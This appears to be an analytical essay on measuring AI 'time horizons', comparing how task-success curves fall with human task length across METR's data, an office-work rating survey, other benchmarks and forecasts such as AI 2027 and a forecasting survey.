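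A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five models' answers to one example, without being told that AI had written them. The worker also estimated how long the task takes a person. Mertens and colleagues counted a rating of 7 or more on a scale of 1 to 9 as a success. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits. By July 2026 they had 60,845 usable ratings, with a success rate of 60% and a median task length of 2 hours 45 minutes.

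The log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time. At that slope, a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 53% of ten-hour tasks. Multiplying the slope per tenfold increase by 0.301 gives b, the slope per doubling. The next table converts the main slopes and adds the horizon ratios they imply.

| Data | Slope per tenfold | Slope per doubling, b | Horizon ratio |
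|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 models | −0.27 | 0.08 | about 140,000 |
| Frontier models only | −0.31 | 0.09 | about 32,000 |
| Models with over 100 billion parameters | −0.32 | 0.10 | about 23,000 |
| Smaller models | −0.23 | 0.07 | about 1.4 million |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | −0.29 | 0.09 | about 60,000 |
| Personal care and service jobs | −0.39 | 0.12 | about 3,600 |
| METR's data, refitted | −1.08 | 0.33 | 19 |

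The last row is Mertens and colleagues' own fit to METR's original data. If −1.08 is a slope per tenfold, like their other slopes, it is about half as steep as METR's average of 0.6 per doubling. Fitting one curve to models of very different strength would explain this, because the average of many shifted curves is flatter than any one of them. If −1.08 is instead per natural-log unit, it matches the slopes of METR's individual models, and the office curve is about one-ninth as steep as METR's, rather than one-quarter.

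Mertens and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for their flat slope. Their data lack the tasks of a few seconds that METR includes, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling many models does not explain the flat slope either, because separate fits for each model were also flat.

They think the main reason is that METR's tasks have fairly definite right answers, while office tasks often don't. Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because computer and mathematical jobs have about the same slope in their survey as other jobs. The format probably matters more. METR's agents have to produce work that passes a test, whereas a worker in the survey judges whether a text of at most 700 words is good enough for a job that may take a person two weeks. Longer tasks have many more places to go wrong, but few of them show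 up in a short answer.

Records of actual use also give a flat curve. Anthropic compared its Claude models' success with the time people would need, using anonymized transcripts that Claude assessed. The Decoder reports that requests through Anthropic's programming interface succeeded about 60% of the time for tasks under one hour and 45% for tasks over five hours. If those groups average half an hour and eight hours, b is about 0.15, compared with 0.55 in METR's fit for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Anthropic's analysis. However, users probably don't give Claude the long tasks they expect it to fail, which would flatten the curve.

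### What a horizon means on a nearly flat curve

On the curve for all 41 models, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is about two and a half seconds. Almost no task in the survey takes less than six minutes, so the 80% figure is an extrapolation. For frontier models released around the third quarter of 2025, the fitted 80% horizon is about three minutes, and Mertens and colleagues report that it never exceeds about five minutes. The calculated 50% horizon for the same models is about 1,300 hours, far longer than any task in the survey.

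On such a curve, tiny differences in success move the horizon a long way. Raising a model's success rate from 50% to 51% at every length near its horizon would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 40%, compared with 5% on a typical METR curve. The effect carries over to growth rates:

doublings of the horizon per year = gain in log-odds per year / b

Frontier models in the survey gained 0.41 in log-odds a year. Dividing by the slope b of 0.093 gives 4.4 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every 2.7 months. With METR's b of 0.58, the same gain would double the horizon only about every 17 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, and they find that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Both measures describe the same progress, but the 2.7-month doubling time is short mostly because the curve is flat. METR's rule would exclude this data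 set because its slope is only about a third of the minimum.

### Errors in the workers' time estimates

A single worker estimated each example's length, and such estimates are noisy. Mertens and colleagues tested whether noise could have flattened a curve as steep as METR's. They took the reported times as correct, simulated results with a slope of −1.08, then added random errors to the times and refitted the curve. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

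This test overstates the required error because the reported times already contain the workers' errors. Those times run from half an hour at the 10th percentile to 25 hours at the 90th, which corresponds to a variance of about 2.3 in natural-log units, including both real differences and errors. In a straight-line approximation, errors shrink the slope to a quarter of its true value if they make up three quarters of the variance, or about 1.75. That corresponds to a median error of a factor of 2.4.

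METR's researchers, who also estimate task lengths, have a median error of about a factor of 2. If the workers were as accurate, their errors would have roughly halved the measured slope, and the true slope would be around −0.5 per tenfold increase in task length. The ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon would then be about 590, still more than a hundred times METR's. Noise could explain much more of the gap than Mertens and colleagues allow, but probably not all of it.

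### Tests for a changing slope

The survey is the only one of these data sets with a direct test for drift in the slope. Mertens and colleagues added a term that lets the slope change steadily with release date, which the comparisons on METR's data lack. Among frontier models, with 31,596 ratings, they found that the slope flattened by 0.027 a year (standard error 0.031), which was not statistically significant. The slope was also almost the same for models from before 2025 (−0.275) and from 2025 onwards (−0.269).

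They also fitted each quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 separately, each with its own slope. The success rates and horizons from these fits stayed close to the lines from a single shared slope. Each quarterly fit uses only a few models, so this is a weaker check than the term for release date.

Despite its size, the survey cannot rule out a meaningful change in slope. The 95% interval runs from slight steepening to a flattening of about 0.09 a year, more than a quarter of the slope. On METR's suite, the same proportional fall would take b from 0.58 to 0.41 in a year, about the slope of Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best estimate implies that the gap between the two horizons widened between mid-2024 and mid-2025, with the 50% horizon doubling every 2.4 months and the 80% horizon every 3.3 months.

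Model size had a clearer effect than release date. Large models did better than small ones mainly on short tasks, which gave them steeper curves, and this difference is statistically significant. If companies release larger models over time, the increase in size could offset some flattening from other causes. The result for release date was about the same when Mertens and colleagues accounted for size.

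### Horizons without timed people

*WeirdML* is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It has no human completion times, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses four language models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on 17 tasks. The resulting 50% horizons doubled about every five months, reaching 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The post gives no 80% horizons.

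Its slopes would be a poor basis for them. The fit pairs every run with all four time estimates, which sometimes differ by more than a factor of ten, and the author expects this to bias the slope. It probably makes the curve too flat. Combining the scores had the opposite effect for GPT-5. In separate fits, the model's horizon was longer on the low scores than on the high ones, so success in the combined data fell faster than human time alone would explain.

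*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates human task times from AI models' results. It fits an item response model like the one Moss used, but estimates each task's difficulty without using human times. On METR's 170 original tasks, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to a task that takes 2.26 times as long. The paper uses this relation to assign human times to tasks in other benchmarks.

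In BRIDGE, the best models had a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of 3. That is lower than METR's usual ratio of about 5, but the two are hard to compare. BRIDGE gives a longer estimated time to a task that models find unusually hard for its length, so uneven difficulty no longer flattens the curve. Liu and colleagues also count a METR task as solved if at least half of a model's runs succeed, which removes the variation between runs.

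The steepness still differs between benchmarks. The average discrimination is 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. At those values, the 50% horizon would be about 1.3 times the 80% horizon on METR's tasks and 2.8 times on GDPval. An AI judge scored the GDPval answers, so this is another case of flatter curves on occupational work judged by opinion.

BRIDGE cannot test for drift, because it gives each task the same discrimination for every model. Liu and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months at both 50% and 80% success, although one of their captions gives seven months at 80%. They also note that o3 has a shorter 80% horizon than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and suggest that reasoning may help more at lower success rates. Their method cannot support this, since it gives a model with higher ability a higher success rate on every task.

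### Cybersecurity and mathematics

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons on cybersecurity tasks, using human completion times from experts. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons at both 50% and 80% success were doubling every eight months, as they would if the slope were constant. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but they solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply these models' reliability falls on longer ones, so the newest models' slopes are unknown in cybersecurity too.

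Success curves in mathematics may be flattening, but the evidence is weak. On the Project Euler problems that Holmes and Schmitt tested, the horizon ratios of OpenAI's models were 2.1 for o4-mini, 2.4 for GPT-5, 1.9 for GPT-5.1, 2.5 for GPT-5.2 and 3.2 for GPT-5.4. From o4-mini to GPT-5.4, the 50% horizon grew almost twelvefold and the 80% horizon sevenfold. But only three or four of the 50 problems are longer than the strongest models' 50% horizons, and METR's suite has a similar shortage of long tasks.

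The ratios also depend on how human time is defined. Using the fifty fastest solvers of each problem instead of the five fastest raises GPT-5.4's ratio from 3.2 to 6.2 but slightly lowers Opus 4.6's, from 2.7 to 2.5. Opus 4.6 has the flattest curve on METR's enlarged suite of software tasks, with a ratio of 10.3, but a fairly steep one on these mathematics problems under either definition.

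## What a changing slope does to forecasts and to conversions between scales

### The lag in months

The 80% horizon is 2/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length later:

lag = (2/β) × doubling time

With β = 0.87 (b = 0.60), the gap is 2.3 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 9 months after the 50% horizon. If they double every seven months, as in METR's original estimate, the lag is about 16 months.

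METR's published TH1.1 horizons show lags of roughly this size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of one hour in February 2025, and twelve months later Claude Opus 4.6 became the first model with an 80% horizon above an hour. GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of three hours in August 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of three hours eight months later, in April 2026. The formula gives a lag of ten months with the common slope and TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days.

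Ord made the same calculation in 2025, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months. Under these assumptions, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 1.6 doublings, or about a year. He also calculated a lag of 14 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, which are two doublings apart. The next table compares his curve with a logistic one at higher success rates.

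| Success rate | Constant hazard, 7-month doubling | Logistic with β = 0.87, 7-month doubling | Logistic with β = 0.87, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 16 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 19 months | 26 months | 15 months |
| 99% | 43 months | 54 months | 31 months |
| 99.9% | 66 months | 81 months | 46 months |

Beyond 99%, each extra nine of reliability takes about 3.3 doublings of the time horizon under a constant hazard and 3.8 on this logistic curve. Ord rounds his figure to two years per nine.

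If curves flatten over time, the wait between the 50% and 80% horizons reaching a given length depends on the slope when the 80% horizon gets there. Suppose the 50% horizon reaches eight hours today, when the slope b is 0.60, and keeps doubling at a steady rate while b falls linearly. The table gives the wait until the 80% horizon also reaches eight hours.

| Fall in b per year | Lag with 4-month doubling | Lag with 7-month doubling |
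|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 months | 16.2 months |
| 0.02 | 9.5 months | 17.0 months |
| 0.05 | 9.9 months | 18.6 months |
| 0.10 | 10.9 months | 24.5 months |
| 0.15 | 12.5 months | never |
| 0.20 | never | never |

"Never" means the 80% horizon starts to shrink before it reaches eight hours, because the curve flattens faster than it moves to the right. The drift of 0.02 a year that fits METR's models up to Opus 4.6 adds less than a month to the lag in either column. Flattening affects a forecast more when growth is slow, because the lag is longer and the slope has more time to change.

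Starting from the wrong slope causes a larger forecasting error than ignoring a slow drift in the slope. Different analyses of Opus 4.6 put the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon between about 4 and 13.8. The highest estimate is 1.8 doublings above the lowest, which is about seven months of progress if horizons double every four months and more than a year if they double every seven.

### Forecasts that depend on the success rate

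The *Timelines Forecast* in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicts when AI will automate coding. It extrapolates METR's time horizons until AI reaches the level of a "superhuman coder", which finishes coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time a company's best engineer would need. The method needs a time horizon and a success rate for that level. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% at the same task length delays the predicted date by the lag in the first table.

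The choice of success rate also affects whether the AI 2027 scenario looks on schedule. A commenter under tdo's post noted that the scenario's superexponential line, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, reached four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes at the time. The commenter saw this as strong evidence against the line and doubted that any model would close the gap that year. None did, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had an 80% horizon of 55 minutes on TH1.1, less than a quarter of the line's four hours. Comparing the line with GPT-5.2's 50% horizon of six and a half hours would have made progress look ahead of the scenario.

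Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI 2027's quantitative measures, taken together, were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

The AI Futures Project later built a model that used METR's horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls the method serviceable but lists two large weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. Changing that assumption alone can move the model's forecast from 2028 to 2050, a much larger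 shift than a lag of 9 or 16 months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. This avoids the choice between 50% and 80% horizons, because failures that take up engineers' time already lower the measured speed-up. The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also relies on speed-ups. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, the forecast concludes that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

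### Moss's dates for a one-month horizon

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives separate dates for the 50% horizon and for the two kinds of 80% horizon, typical and marginal. Moss fitted several growth trends to the TH1.1 data, and they all fit about equally well but predict different dates for when the horizon will reach one month.

| Trend | 50% | 80%, typical | 80%, marginal | Lag of marginal 80% behind 50% |
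|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (steady doubling) | Sep 2028 | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 | 25 months |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 | 17 months |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 | 14 months |

A fourth trend, which levels off, almost never reaches a month.

Under the linear trend, horizons double every 4.3 months, so a 25-month lag between the 50% and 80% horizons is nearly six doublings. The 50% horizon would then be more than 50 times the 80% horizon, far above any ratio METR has published. With the common ratio of 5.2, the 80% horizon on the linear trend would reach one month in mid-2029, about ten months after the 50% horizon does.

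Choosing the marginal horizon over the typical one moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 11 months on the quadratic trend, 14 on the power law and 20 on the linear trend. Moss writes that this choice moves the dates by no more than about a year, which is true of the quadratic trend and roughly true of the power law, but not of the linear trend. The difference is smaller on the two curved trends because they speed up, so they cover the same number of doublings in less time. On these trends, the lag between the 50% horizon and the marginal 80% horizon also shrinks as horizons grow. On the quadratic trend, the marginal 80% horizon reaches 125 years 12 months after the 50% horizon does, while on the linear trend the lag stays at 25 months.

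The shape of the trend matters more than the success rate only in forecasts that look far ahead. The three trends reach a one-month horizon at 50% success within ten months of each other, which is less than the lag of the marginal 80% horizon on any of them. Their dates for a 125-year horizon span two and a half years.

All of these dates may be too late. According to Faisal's report on METR's November 2026 update, models can finish tasks of about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If those figures are for 50% success, the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours around mid-2027. At the common slope, the 80% horizon would follow in early 2028.

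### What forecasters expected by the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which respondents predicted the 80% horizon directly. They were AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events), and members of the public. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon METR had published was an hour and a half.

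| Group | Median forecast of the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Median year for an 80% horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two medians.

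The experts' end-of-year forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the pace METR originally estimated. Their 2030 date for reaching eight hours implies much slower growth. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, so the horizon would double about every two and a half to three years. From Mythos Preview's level, eight hours is 1.4 doublings away, which would take between five and ten months at doubling times of four to seven months. The two questions were separate, and a median date can be late because some experts expect long delays, but the two answers are still hard to reconcile.

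Part of the surprise may have come from the slope. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released about two months apart, the 80% horizon grew 2.7-fold, while METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 1.3 times the Opus figure. If the true 50% horizon is near that bound, a steeper curve accounts for a factor of about two in the growth of the 80% horizon. A forecaster who extrapolated the previous winter's slow growth in the 80% horizon would have missed this increase.

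Forecasts of AI progress have generally been too slow in recent years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while experts did so by less.

### Doublings, log-odds and Elo points

The slope per doubling, b, also converts doublings of a model's horizon into log-odds of success. When the horizon doubles and the slope stays the same, the log-odds rise by b on tasks of every length. At b = 0.6, a model that succeeded on half of all two-hour tasks before the doubling succeeds on 65% of them after it.

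Elo, the rating system used in chess, expresses odds as differences in points. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. We can apply Elo to time horizons by treating each attempt as a game between the model and the task, which the model wins if it succeeds. Each doubling of the horizon then adds about 174 × b points to the model's rating.

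| Slope per doubling, b | Elo points per doubling of the horizon | Growth in the horizon from a gain of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 122 | 10-fold |
| 0.60 | 104 | 14-fold |
| 0.58 | 101 | 16-fold |
| 0.50 | 87 | 24-fold |
| 0.40 | 69 | 54-fold |
| 0.08 | 14 | over 300 million-fold |

The last row uses the slope from the office-work survey by Mertens and colleagues. Near the common slope, doubling the time horizon adds about 100 points. Applying that rule to a model with b = 0.4 overstates its gain in points by almost half. The error is larger when converting points to horizons, because the slope is in an exponent. A 400-point gain means a 14-fold longer horizon at b = 0.6 and a 54-fold longer one at b = 0.4.

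Going from 50% to 80% success takes 241 points whatever the slope, because the odds rise from even to 4 to 1. The lag is therefore the time models need to gain 241 points on tasks of a fixed length. At b = 0.6 and a four-month doubling time, they gain 26 points a month, so the lag is again about nine months.

These constants describe tasks drawn at random from those of a given length. A doubling of ability adds more points on a single task, because differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length flatten the pooled curve. In the earlier example with a fourfold spread in difficulty, the model gains 241 points per doubling on any single task but only about 125 on the pooled curve. Ratings from head-to-head votes between chatbots measure how often people prefer one model's answer to another's, so the slope of a success curve cannot convert them into horizons.

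The conversion also assumes a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. With illustrative slopes of 0.1 per doubling inside that range and 0.6 above it, growing the horizon tenfold takes about 58 points from 3 minutes to 30 minutes and about 350 points from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Curves that cross

If two models have different slopes, their curves cross, and which model is better depends on the task length. On TH1.0, Claude Opus 4.5 has a longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a shorter 80% horizon. Their fitted curves cross at tasks of about 50 minutes, where both models succeed about 74% of the time, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the longer horizon only at success rates above 74%.

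| Human time | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Lead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 91% | 95% | 94 points |
| 30 min | 79% | 81% | 20 points |
| 2 h | 62% | 56% | −37 points |
| 8 h | 43% | 30% | −94 points |

When one model does better on short tasks and the other on long tasks, no single ability number can describe the difference between them. Their ranking by average score over the whole suite would depend on how many short and long tasks the suite contains.

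The crossing is uncertain because it depends on the slopes, and METR's estimates of them are noisy. On TH1.1 the two curves still cross, but at about 35 minutes and 82% success, so Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon at both 50% and 80%, though by only one minute at 80%. The evidence for a crossing is somewhat better for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 80% horizons are 20 minutes apart.

### When one ability number is enough

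With a common slope, every model's log-odds fall along parallel lines that never cross. The better of two models is then better at every length, and its lead in points is the same everywhere. A single ability score, α, gives every horizon:

log2(horizon at p) = (α − log-odds of p) / b

Charts of ability, of 50% horizons and of 80% horizons would then all have the same shape.

Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which come from a fit with a common slope, match the logarithms of METR's 50% horizons almost perfectly after linear rescaling (R² = 0.996). Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may in effect be a chart of ability, labelled in units of human time. They think the straight-line assumption is accurate enough over the whole suite to give good ability estimates, even though it distorts horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

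This match is evidence only about 50% horizons. The 50% horizons on METR's chart span about eight doublings, with a standard deviation of roughly 2.7, so an R² of 0.996 leaves a typical error of 0.17 doublings, or about 13%. A model's separate slope therefore hardly affects where METR places it on the 50% chart. The ability scores could still match the 80% horizons much less closely. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same 50% horizon, but their 80% horizons are 0.7 doublings apart.

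### Converting benchmark scores into 80% horizons

Errors in the slope add up when a forecaster chains several conversions. METR has not measured every new model, so some analysts estimate horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one ability score. To get an 80% horizon this way, they have to assume a horizon length for a given score and a gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

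*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. For 1 September 2026, the ECI conversion gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The AI 2027 scenario overshoots both companies' figures by a factor of more than 100.

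Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a program can score, whereas real work is messier. That probably explains much of the gap, but comparing horizons at 80% success also widens it if success curves for real work are flatter. Suppose the 50% horizon is 5 times the 80% horizon on METR's tasks and 10 times on internal research tasks. A 33-fold gap at 80% success would then be only 16-fold at 50%.

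Naam also responds to the objection that some of the internal tasks are impossible. Such tasks would shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. At b = 0.6, the impossible tasks would divide the 80% horizon by 2.2 and the 50% horizon by 1.3.
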